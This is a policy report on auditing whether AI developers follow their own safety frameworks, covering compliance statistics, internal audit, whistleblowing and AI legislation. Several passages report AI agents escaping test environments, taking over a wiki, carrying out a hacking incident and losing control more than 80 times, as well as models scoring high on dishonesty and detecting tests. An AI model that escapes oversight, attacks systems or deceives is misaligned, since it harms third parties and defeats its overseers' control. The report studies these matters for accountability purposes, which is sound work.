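The condition reflects a serious argument. If Anthropic stopped while an equally advanced rival carried on, the dangerous model would still be built at about the same time, possibly by a company with weaker safeguards. A pledge that a company would abandon under pressure is also worth little, and publicly revising it is more honest than secretly breaking it.

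However, the pledge was supposed to hold under competitive pressure. A company in a close race is more tempted to launch without safeguards than one that is far ahead and can pause more easily, yet the new condition releases it from the pledge. Once several developers make their caution depend on what their rivals do, each can cite the others to justify being less cautious. An auditor also could not check the condition without knowing what counts as a significant lead and who measures it.

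Version 3 of Anthropic's policy loosened the commitment to pause, but it also built the policy around regular risk reports and published safety plans. An auditor would record the two changes separately, because new reports do not make up for a weaker commitment to pause, though a company should still get credit for publishing them.

A developer's compliance score can rise when it drops criteria from its framework, even if it is following fewer of its original procedures. Suppose Norland meets eight of its ten criteria in one year, then rewrites its framework to drop the two it failed. The following year it also stops testing the fast variant of its models, and so fails one of the remaining eight. Its score rises from 80% to 88%, but on the original ten criteria it falls to 70%. Publishing both figures takes the auditors little extra work if they keep collecting evidence on the dropped criteria.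 Norland may object that it never agreed to be audited against a withdrawn promise, so the contract should settle this before the first audit.

### Evidence of improvement

More developers now have a written procedure, including ten of the sixteen companies that promised in Seoul to publish one. This is progress on that promise, and a company's compliance can decline only once it has a procedure to follow. The published frameworks may still require little, as the low scores from SaferAI's researchers suggest.

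Survey responses are weaker evidence. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute behind the AI Safety Index, told Axios that companies had shown little or no interest in its survey at first and that the latest replies show "that they care". Yet xAI has stopped answering the survey, and participation in the transparency index fell sharply. Filling in the survey takes much less time than documenting the transparency index's 100 indicators, so companies may be choosing the easier form of openness.

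Some companies did better after criticism. xAI published nothing with Grok 4 in July 2025, but it published a card for its coding model the following month and was still publishing cards in April 2026. Google produced a longer report on Gemini 2.5 and eventually named the British institute. OpenAI explained its treatment of the Pro version of GPT-5 two months after the complaints about o3-pro, though this improvement does not seem to have lasted. Other causes are possible in each case, including the laws then approaching in California and Europe.

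The transparency researchers can make a stronger claim about their own influence. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of 16 companies disclosed nothing at the end of 2024 about how they protect model weights. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed their measures against theft, and Wan and colleagues say that some did so for the first time because of the index. The two lists of companies differ, but disclosure prompted by a scorer's request is about as direct an effect as this kind of evidence can show. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition. A company can evidently publish nearly everything the index covers, although IBM sells mainly to businesses that want such assurances and its models are not among the most capable.

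### How little a few releases can prove

Suppose a developer published its system card on time for nine of ten releases in one year and seven of ten in the next. A newspaper could report that late cards had tripled. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large.

Four of the twenty releases had late cards. Randomly dividing the releases into two years of ten would split the late ones two and two 42% of the time, and one and three or more unevenly the other 58%. This gives a p-value of about 0.58, and researchers usually call a difference significant only when the p-value is below 0.05.

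Compliance may still have changed. A rough 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a 14-point improvement to a 54-point decline, so the data are about as consistent with a large decline as with no change. Starting from nine out of ten, the developer would have to fall to three out of ten for the test to give a clearly significant result (p of about 0.02). Even a fall to four gives a p-value of 0.06. Detecting a fall from 90% to 70% would take about 40 releases in each year, since 36 on time in the first year and 28 in the second gives a p-value just under 0.05. Few developers release even ten major models a year.

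The transparency index has the same problem. Seven of the nine repeat companies scored lower in 2025. If each company had been equally likely to rise or fall, there would have been about an 18% chance of at least seven moving in the same direction.

A larger sample doesn't make a comparison reliable if the mix of companies has changed. The fall in participation from 14 of 19 companies to 7 of 23 is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.01). But it could mean either that companies became less willing to participate or that the longer list included more unwilling companies. Pooling every developer's system cards has the same problem, because a year in which a secretive company releases many models would look like a general decline. Anyone who pools developers should also report each one separately.

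Auditors can get more out of the same few releases by recording how late a card was instead of only whether it was late. A developer whose cards come out on launch day one year and between one and six weeks afterwards the next has plainly changed, even if a yes/no count of ten releases would leave room for doubt. The public record would support a count of this kind if someone kept it by fixed rules:

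- List every model, variant and preview, with the date when customers first had access.
- Record the date of each card and the versions it covers, and update the entry if a fuller report follows.
- Keep a dated copy of the framework in force on the day of release, and mark the release against that copy and against the strictest earlier one.

The auditors do not need a significance test to act on a single developer's failures. If Norland sells a model that nobody tested for cyberattack ability, it has to run the test, whether or not its record is worse than last year's.

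## Organisational conditions that keep evaluation procedures in use

Norland can run a missed cyberattack test in a few days. To run it for the next release without an auditor asking, it needs someone responsible for the test, computing time reserved for it, and a manager willing to delay the launch. Health-care researchers have studied similar conditions in hospitals and clinics, mostly by asking staff why some procedures lasted and others lapsed.

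Many procedures lapse. When researchers checked on doctors more than a year after a clinical guideline was introduced, adherence had fallen in about half of the cases. The studies were few and prone to bias, so the figure is rough.

### What hospital staff credit

Brown, Gude and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical Performance Feedback Intervention Theory (CP-FIT)*, drew together 65 papers in which researchers had interviewed or observed people receiving feedback. They describe feedback as a cycle in which someone chooses a goal, collects data and reports the result, and the recipients then have to read, understand and accept it, decide what to do and do it. If any step fails, the cycle stops.

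Every step of audit and feedback takes work, and hospitals have limited time and staff. Feedback worked better where the organisation had spare capacity and few competing duties, senior managers supported it, and someone was dedicated to making it succeed. Recipients also had to trust the data. One Californian doctor, whose report listed 32 of his 91 diabetic patients as having missing or poor test results, found six mistakes in the first two pages he checked.

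Brown and colleagues also found that care improved more when an organisation changed its systems than when individuals resolved to try harder. Changing how a ward stores medicines reduces delays for every patient, while a nurse who tries to be quicker helps one patient at a time.

Reviews of what keeps health programmes going list similar conditions. In *Built to last?*, 99 of the studies reviewed named a factor inside the organisation. Of these, 61 mentioned leadership, 50 staffing and turnover, 42 culture and 37 funding. Turnover makes programmes harder to sustain because the remaining staff have to train newcomers while short-handed. *The barriers and facilitators influencing the sustainability of hospital-based interventions* reports that clear accountability for roles helped in 23 of 32 studies.

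These counts show how often people mention a factor, which may differ from how much it matters. Staff on a failed programme may find it easier to blame a lack of management support than their own loss of interest. *A systematic review to determine the effect of strategies*, the protocol for a newer review, describes the usual factors as "perceived by stakeholders". Brown and colleagues accept that even a factor they have high confidence in could have a negligible effect on patients.

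| Condition | Where the evidence comes from | Equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Support from senior managers | Interviews and case studies | An executive who will accept a later launch |
| Spare capacity | Interviews; also fits the British payment data, where the more complex tasks declined most | Staff and computing time reserved for tests |
| Trusted data | Interviews | Logs that engineers accept as accurate |
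| Named owners | Interviews; comparisons between trials also link local champions to larger gains | One role responsible for each step |
| Routines that survive turnover | Interviews, and a few follow-ups of checks built into hospital systems | Software that blocks a sign-off until the tests are complete |

None of the evidence in the table comes from randomly assigning the conditions to organisations. Randomised trials show that feedback improves practice on average, but explanations of why it works better in some places come mainly from interviews. Auditors can use the table to decide where to look, but they should not mark a developer down for lacking a condition if it follows its procedure anyway.

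Turnover seems particularly relevant to AI developers because they are growing so fast. Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and when a company doubles in a year, at least half of its staff were not there for the previous year's audit. Norland should therefore assign each step to a role, with a deputy, so that someone is still responsible for it when a staff member leaves.

The second is changing the system rather than asking people to try harder. After learning that its cyberattack test had four attempts per task instead of ten, Norland could remind its engineers of the rule or set the test software to run ten attempts by default. The default will still be there when the engineers have moved on. Someone could change it without telling anyone, so the software should also record who changed it and when.

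In the interviews, hospital staff often rejected feedback that they saw as punishment. Reporting their results to outsiders provoked anxiety and anger, and there was little evidence that it improved care. This is a problem for a scheme that publishes its results. The public comparisons in Wisconsin had a more favourable result, but they compared whole hospitals. Publishing findings under the company's name, and never under an engineer's, should avoid some of the harm.

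### An internal audit function

Outside auditors are present for only a few weeks, so a developer needs its own way of noticing lapses for the rest of the year. Companies listed on a stock exchange normally have an internal audit department for this. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) adapt the idea to AI developers in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, drawing on professional standards and on practice in banks and other industries. They do not test the design at a developer.

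A chief audit executive runs the internal audit department and reports directly to the board, which approves its annual audit plan. The auditors work separately from the product and safety teams, and their pay and career prospects should not depend on launches. An engineer who moves into internal audit needs a cooling-off period before checking anything they helped build.

**Audit frequency.** Professional standards require internal auditors to reassess the company's risks at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends a quarterly review. Auditors typically audit high-risk areas every year and low-risk ones every two to three years. Gomez and colleagues note that major model releases come about every 110 days, so about three would occur between yearly audits. They suggest quarterly or half-yearly audits for the riskiest areas or after a serious incident, quick reviews when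 something unexpected happens, and continuous automatic checks. Even a quick review takes six to eight weeks, which is up to half the time between releases.

**What it may see.** In principle, internal auditors can see everything. Gomez and colleagues sort the information into four types:

- structural, such as safety policies and organisation charts;
- procedural, such as test methods and system documentation;
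- operational, such as interviews and incident records;
- technical, such as logs, test results and model weights.

The last type is the most dangerous if it leaks, but auditors who see only policies and documented methods can judge only whether a procedure looks sensible on paper. If a company withholds more than that, the auditors should say that they can give only limited assurance.

Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model, audits of the systems around it, and governance audits, which check, among other things, whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Governance audits are the cheapest, and their findings stay valid longest, but a company's documents can look sound when its practice is poor. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but attackers exploited a known weakness that it had not patched.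 An internal auditor who checks that an executive signed off Norland's tests should therefore also read the test logs.

| | Safety team | Internal audit | Outside compliance auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Designs and runs the tests, and advises on launch | Checks whether staff followed the procedure | Check the same thing for outsiders as well |
| Reports to | Management | The board | The board and the public |
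| Presence | Permanent | Permanent | A few weeks at a time |
| Access | Whatever the tests need | Everything, in principle | Whatever the contract allows |
| Main weakness | Would be checking its own work | Works for the company it checks, usually in private | Know the company less well and need its consent |

The company can also hire outsiders to do some or all of its internal auditing. Gomez and colleagues favour keeping an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists, because secret material can then stay with employees while the outsiders add expertise and credibility. A company can change the mix over time. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

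At an AI developer, internal audit would probably be most useful for the short check of dates and automatic records at every release. Outside auditors could then re-check a sample on their half-yearly visit, which would spare the testing staff some repeated questions. Much depends on the board, though, because an internal auditor can report the same missing test three times to directors who never raise it with the chief executive. Outside auditors should therefore ask to see what the board did with the last few reports.

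### Pressure to release

In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing eight people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, compared with months in the past. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and one said that some dangerous abilities had emerged only after two months of testing.

OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the work, and that it had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. The newspaper also reported that testers often worked on an earlier version than the one released to the public. OpenAI said the versions were basically identical.

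Both sides could be right about the testing time. Software can run in an afternoon a benchmark that once took people weeks, so fewer days need not mean less testing. But automation doesn't shorten a two-week attack by an outside team, and GPT-4's testers complained that some abilities take time to find. The report also relied on anonymous sources and covered only one company. A short testing period would not breach a framework that sets no minimum.

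A launch date can make a breach certain before anyone has started testing. Suppose Norland's outside attack takes 14 days, and staff then need five days to deal with the findings and get a signature, so the procedure takes at least 19 days from the final version of the model. If management announces a launch date ten days after that version is due, Norland will break its own rule however careful its engineers are. An internal auditor could point this out months earlier, while management can still move the date without cancelling an announcement.

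Pressure also affects how people interpret results. Holden Karnofsky helped design Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, under which crossing a threshold could have forced the company to slow down. Explaining why Anthropic loosened its pledge to pause, he said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher). Karnofsky does not believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. He was defending the change, so he had a reason to stress the old policy's drawbacks, but few insiders have described this problem so openly.

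This is a reason for Norland's criteria that staff set thresholds in writing before they see any results, and that a named executive compares the results with the thresholds. It is also a reason to check results that fall just within a limit. xAI's coding model exceeded the company's own 50% limit on dishonesty, and xAI then released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. That result may be sound, but an auditor should ask how many versions and settings the staff tried before they got it.

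Google's updated Deep Think may be another case of a product launched before its documentation was published. At release, Google pointed to the evaluations of the older Gemini 3 Pro. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model, which would mean customers had used an unannounced model for seven days. The timing is consistent with this, but it does not prove that Google skipped any tests. Internal records would quickly show which model Deep Think used.

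### Freedom to speak to evaluators

Auditors rely on staff to report tests missing from the records. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October 2026 may have made its staff less willing to do so.

OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for breaking "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a 9 October statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described in an open letter, and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR they had violated policies more than once and that the problem went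 beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI suspected the three researchers it dismissed of leaking its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set messages to disappear on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason it gave for the dismissals.

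All three deny sharing confidential information and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak, OpenAI's contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation, says he lost his job over how he communicated with METR, though communicating with METR was part of that job. Balesni says he had permission to talk to the outside researcher and had removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. The researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, denies leaking anything to the press. Wang says OpenAI told her it dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she reported it herself when she opened a sensitive message by mistake.

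Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is normal but prevents anyone from checking its explanation. A developer must be able to dismiss staff who leak model designs, and if that is what happened, OpenAI was enforcing an ordinary rule. But if the researchers are right, OpenAI punished them for contact with outsiders that it had asked for or approved.

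Either way, as Mowshowitz argued, the remaining staff may now be warier of outsiders. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI responds that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. The three also feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but METR was among the assessors OpenAI announced in November.

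The law offers these employees little protection. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who says that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or to people inside their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. He thinks this is probably right. An outside auditor is normally a private third party, so the protection has to come from the developer's own rules and the audit contract.

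Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic's agreement with METR contains the beginnings of one, because it tells employees to share information except in listed categories such as model architectures. A list like that might have prevented part of the dispute at OpenAI, which was about architectures. For a compliance audit, the developer could put four things in writing:

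- which subjects staff may not discuss with the auditors, with everything else allowed;
- which messaging system to use, so that nobody has to choose a private one;
- a promise not to discipline anyone for a conversation that followed these rules;
- a duty to tell the auditors when someone they have interviewed leaves, and to let them speak to that person.

The last item would have been useful after Korbak left, since investigators can lose much of their knowledge of a company when they lose their main contact there.

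### Developers' accounts of their own lapses

Some developers have reported breaking their own procedures. In October 2024, Anthropic announced an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy and published the results of its first review of how well it had followed the earlier version. It found that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late, had been unclear about where to record changes to its provisional evaluations, and might have got slightly better performance from the model in some tests by using standard techniques. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed at most a minimal risk to safety.

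The lapses were small and publishing them did Anthropic little harm, but it was still useful, because outsiders could hardly have discovered a three-day delay. Anthropic concluded that it needed to track compliance better and that the policy should allow more flexibility. Better tracking makes the next lapse easier to catch. More flexibility may be sensible when a deadline is arbitrary, but the same delay may then no longer count as a lapse. An auditor should therefore check whether a developer responded to its own finding by changing what staff do or by changing the rule.

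Later admissions have been harder to find or slower to arrive. In the introduction to its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said it was activating the safeguards that went with the model's "High" rating for cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet the standard in its framework. Most readers would have stopped at the introduction and missed this.

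Nolan reports that OpenAI also announced, around the beginning of October, that it had alerted more than 100 organisations to misbehaviour by its AI agents. It had reportedly known for months that its agents had taken over a German wiki, but did not disclose this until independent researchers revealed it. OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosure. A company that is slow to disclose misbehaviour by its models may also be slow to disclose that its staff skipped a test, though these are different matters.

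Outside reviewers can make a self-report more credible. In 2025 Anthropic wrote an analysis of the risk that its models would sabotage its work, and then gave METR written answers, interviews and a checklist of the assumptions behind the analysis. METR identified where the evidence was strong and where it was limited. A developer could have its list of lapses reviewed in the same way.

Nobody appears to have measured whether AI developers that report their own lapses go on to comply better. A plain count of published lapses would be misleading, because it can make a developer that checks carefully and reports honestly look worse than one that doesn't check. Suppose one developer breaks its procedure ten times in a year, notices eight of the lapses and publishes all eight, while another breaks its procedure twenty times, notices two and publishes both. The first would look four times worse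 although it had half as many lapses.

A compliance audit can avoid this problem by comparing the developer's private list of lapses with its own findings. The auditors should finish their search before they see the list. Suppose Norland has recorded eight lapses, the auditors find ten, and five are on both lists. Norland caught half of the lapses the auditors found, and that share measures its self-checking much better than the number it published.

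The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many lapses both searches missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second. Norland had found five of the auditors' ten lapses. If it found half of all lapses, its list of eight would be half of about 16. The two lists together contain 13, so about three remain undiscovered. The method assumes that the two searches were independent and that every lapse was equally easy to find. A test that somebody ran and then deleted would be hard for both to find, so the true number is probably higher.

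If auditors did this at several developers over several years, they could begin to answer the question about self-reporting by checking whether companies that catch more of their own lapses have fewer at the next audit.

### Signs an auditor can check

Each of these takes a few hours at most, and the answer should come from a dated record wherever one exists:

- **Who can delay a release, and has anyone done it?** Ask for the name, the date and the reason. If nobody ever has, ask what happened the last time a test finished late.
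- **Does the launch schedule leave enough time?** Compare the days between the final version and the launch with the days that the procedure needs.
- **Who took computing time from the tests?** Look for reservations that someone cancelled or cut, and who approved it.
- **Does every step have an owner now?** Pick two steps whose owners have left, and see how long each one went without a successor.
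- **Can someone launch without the tests?** Ask staff to show what the release software does when a result is missing, and for a list of the times that anyone overrode it.
- **When did the board last discuss a lapse?** Read the minutes and see what changed afterwards.
- **What had the company already found?** Compare its own list with the auditors'.
- **May staff speak freely?** Read the written rule, then ask a few people in private whether they believe it.

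## Legal duties and penalties behind the audits

A developer can decline to answer any of these questions unless a contract or law requires an answer. Most of the new AI laws require developers to write down an evaluation procedure and publish some account of it, but do much less to check whether developers followed it. Illinois goes furthest by requiring annual independent audits, but these start only in 2028.

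### What each instrument requires

| Instrument | In force | Who writes the evaluation procedure | Who checks that the developer followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | The developer, within requirements in the Act and the Code | The developer, at least once a year; the European Commission can investigate |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | The developer | The Attorney General, who can sue |
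| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The developer | The state, which can sue |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | The developer | An independent auditor, every year |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed 29 September 2026, voluntary | The developer | An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator |

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. Because the company must implement its framework as well as publish it, skipping a test the framework requires breaks the law and can lead to a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The Attorney General enforces the law, according to the law firm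 Morrison Foerster (2025).

The developer must also assess catastrophic risks and publish a transparency report with each new model. SB 53 therefore makes the standard in the audit cycle compulsory, along with some publication. It requires developers to measure the model's risks, but does not require anyone to measure compliance on a schedule, agree on a correction or check again later.

Legislators softened the bill before passing it. An analysis for the California Legislature lists the changes, several of which matter to an auditor:

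- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- A false or misleading statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.
- Contractors lost the whistleblower protection that employees have, which probably leaves out many outside testers.
- Risk assessments of models that a company uses only internally go to the state's Office of Emergency Services as confidential summaries, so the public would not see the assessment of a model like the unreleased one involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

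The EU's AI Act binds companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The company must evaluate such a model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

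A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how companies can meet the Act. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter comes closer to audit and feedback than any American law now in force. At least every 12 months, a signatory must assess how well it has followed its own framework, list each instance where it did not, give the reasons, and set out corrective measures. The weakness is that the signatory does all this itself. Independent outsiders test the model but do not audit the company's conduct, much like the arrangements at OpenAI. Outside testing is not required if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

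The publication requirement is also weaker, since companies give the unredacted framework to the Commission's AI Office and need only give the public a summary. But the penalties are much larger. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model.

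New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law and requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, which gives a developer some reason to correct the first.

The Illinois audits could vary a great deal in depth, because many kinds of review can count as an audit under a statute. A three-week search of the test systems would qualify, and an afternoon spent reading documents the company had compiled might too. The audit report should therefore state its assurance level.

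Two Californian bills deal with the auditors themselves. A 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but a certified developer would have had a defence if someone sued over harm from its model. AB 1405, in its 2025 text, would set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register would make an auditor's poor record easier to find, which would help discourage developers from shopping around for a lenient one.

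**The White House Accord.** The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed this single page with Donald Trump. On paper it covers more of the audit cycle than SB 53 does. According to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will:

1. monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment;
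2. empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems;
3. work with an independent "auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended";
4. designate an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company corrects what they identify.

The third item is close to a compliance audit. But a company could satisfy it by hiring a firm that only tests safeguards, and no one has to publish the results or repeat the assessment by a set date. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is also no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, though the companies will meet to agree on standards.

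There is no penalty either. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump described the approach as "self-policing". The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology evolves. A federal task force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the start of February 2027, which may show whether the government agrees.

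### When the company can rewrite the standard

SB 53 and the RAISE Act hold a company to a document that it wrote and can change. California requires developers to publish any material change to their framework within 30 days, with a justification, which makes weakened commitments easier to spot but doesn't prevent them.

Suppose Norland's framework requires a test in which outsiders attack its safeguards. Norland deletes that requirement on 1 March and launches a model without the test on 10 March. It has until 31 March to publish the new text, three weeks after customers got the model. A prosecutor could argue that the old text still bound Norland at launch because it was the only one the public could read. That seems a reasonable interpretation, but Norland's lawyers would say the company had complied with the framework it actually had.

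The penalty also makes precise promises riskier for developers. A developer that promises ten attempts per task and makes eight has broken the law, while one that promises "appropriate testing" and makes two probably hasn't. An analyst writing for the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm", as Albergotti (2025) reports in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*. The analyst was arguing for less regulation, but a company's lawyers would notice the same thing when drafting a framework. Anthropic's decision to file a second, thinner framework under the law is consistent with this incentive.

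EU law partly protects against companies weakening their own safety frameworks. Article 55 of the AI Act directly imposes a duty to evaluate, so a company that deletes a test from its framework must still show that it evaluated the model properly. The Code of Practice also requires a dated changelog for every revision and a framework that remains at least as good as the state of the art. The AI Office must then decide whether a deletion leaves the framework below that level, which takes expertise and a willingness to argue with large companies.

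A waiting period would be simpler. A law or audit contract could provide that a weaker requirement takes effect 60 days after publication and never applies to a model already in testing. Norland would then have had to arrange the attack before its March launch. A developer with a good reason to drop a test would have to keep running it for two months, which is a small burden unless the test itself is dangerous. Stricter requirements could apply immediately.

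### Enforcement so far

The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. Its mildest tool is a request for information, and it can fine a company that ignores one or answers misleadingly. Auditors' records would also be useful here, since a company with a dated log of its tests could answer within days.

At the end of September, a US Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The agency's main consumer-protection power covers unfair and deceptive practices, which could in principle include breaking a public safety promise. The Accord might therefore have some legal force.

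State attorneys general have moved faster, mostly because of the Hugging Face break-in. After the break-in, 15 states together demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued a subpoena about the same events. California opened a formal investigation, served its own subpoena in September, and on 16 November became the first state to sue over the attacks.

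### California's suit against OpenAI

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws in its caption. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the civil code's public nuisance provision covers conduct that harms a whole community or a large number of people. Neither law depends on what OpenAI wrote in its framework. The caption does not cite SB 53, but that statute could still play a part because the word "unlawful" in the Unfair Competition Law allows the state to rely on breaches of other statutes.

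The state alleges that OpenAI ran tests on models it knew to be dangerous, in an environment they could escape from, while assuring the public that it kept strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Unlike most of the cases that critics have raised, the state's case is not based on a test that OpenAI skipped before a release. In the terms of a compliance audit, the questions are whether OpenAI ran the tests as specified and described them truthfully.

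If auditors had marked "staff monitor every test session" as not met in June, the state could have used the finding against OpenAI, but fixing the lapse that month might have prevented the break-in.

OpenAI itself told the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks. The figure then became the most quoted part of the state's case. Another developer could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to count such incidents.

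The US Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of a fine when a company finds a violation through a systematic audit, discloses it within 21 days and normally corrects it within 60. The company still pays back whatever it gained from the violation. A similar provision in an AI law would make it less risky for developers to search thoroughly for their own lapses. It would also reward them for correcting those lapses, which most current AI laws do not do.

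The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation, answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If this is accurate, the state got much less through its legal powers than METR and Redwood's two researchers, who read OpenAI's internal code and documents by invitation. This isn't so surprising, since a company has more to fear from a prosecutor than from an evaluator, but it suggests that legal compulsion alone does not give auditors access to the test logs.

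OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that every major AI lab had found the same problem and that the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He added that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's Office and would continue to. A problem shared by other developers is a fair reason to want rules for the whole industry, but it does not answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions. No court has ruled on these claims.

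The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2), an insignificant sum for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted every person who received a misleading statement, and a million such people would bring the maximum to $5 billion. With a range this wide, it is hard to judge how well the penalties would deter violations.

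The court order that California is seeking may matter more. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. If OpenAI let these corrective measures lapse, the state could return to court.

### Should the law require audits before release?

Some people want the law to require outside checks before a release, with the power to stop it. California came close to something like this in 2024, when the legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to SlashGear's *How California Leads The Way*, the bill would have required safety testing before release and a means of shutting a model down. The law firm Steptoe notes that the earlier proposals also included third-party audits, which SB 53 left out.

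In 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed barring developers from deploying advanced models unless they took part in a federal evaluation programme. More recently, some legislators have proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits, according to Head Topics' *California Attorney General Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over Autonomous AI Cyberattacks*.

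The argument for checking before release is that some harms cannot be undone. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, an audit report eight weeks after launch is too late, and a developer that has published the model's weights cannot take them back. Supporters can also cite the British payment data, which suggest that practice gets worse when outsiders stop attaching consequences to it.

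Opponents worry about delay, cost and standards that become fixed too early. Albergotti recounts that OpenAI warned legislators in 2025 that they might create the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA, California's environmental review law of 1970, began as a modest requirement but led to long court battles over construction. Anthropic replied in effect that SB 53 would only formalise what it and others already did, and that without it companies might be tempted to put growth ahead of safety.

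The strength of the cost argument depends on the kind of audit. Three auditors on site for three weeks make nine auditor-weeks of work. At an assumed $10,000 per auditor-week, two such audits a year and a short check at each of six releases would cost about $240,000, or 0.05% of revenue for the smallest company that SB 53's main duties cover. The time of the developer's own testing staff would matter more than the auditors' fees, and delaying a launch by weeks could cost far more than either.

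The worry about premature standards is stronger. If a law had set a pass mark on a particular biology benchmark in 2024, developers might still be testing to it now, although models have changed a great deal and some can detect when they are being tested. A company could then cite the legal pass as proof of safety. This is a good argument against writing test scores into statutes, but it barely applies to a compliance audit, which checks whether the company ran the tests it chose.

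Others think both sides have put the burden of proof in the wrong place. Under most evaluation regimes, a model can be sold unless someone, often an outsider with limited access and only a few weeks, shows that it is dangerous. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, two AI governance researchers, argued in 2024 that developers should instead have to state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, such as the assumption that staff drew out the model's full abilities, and should have to stop development if they cannot.

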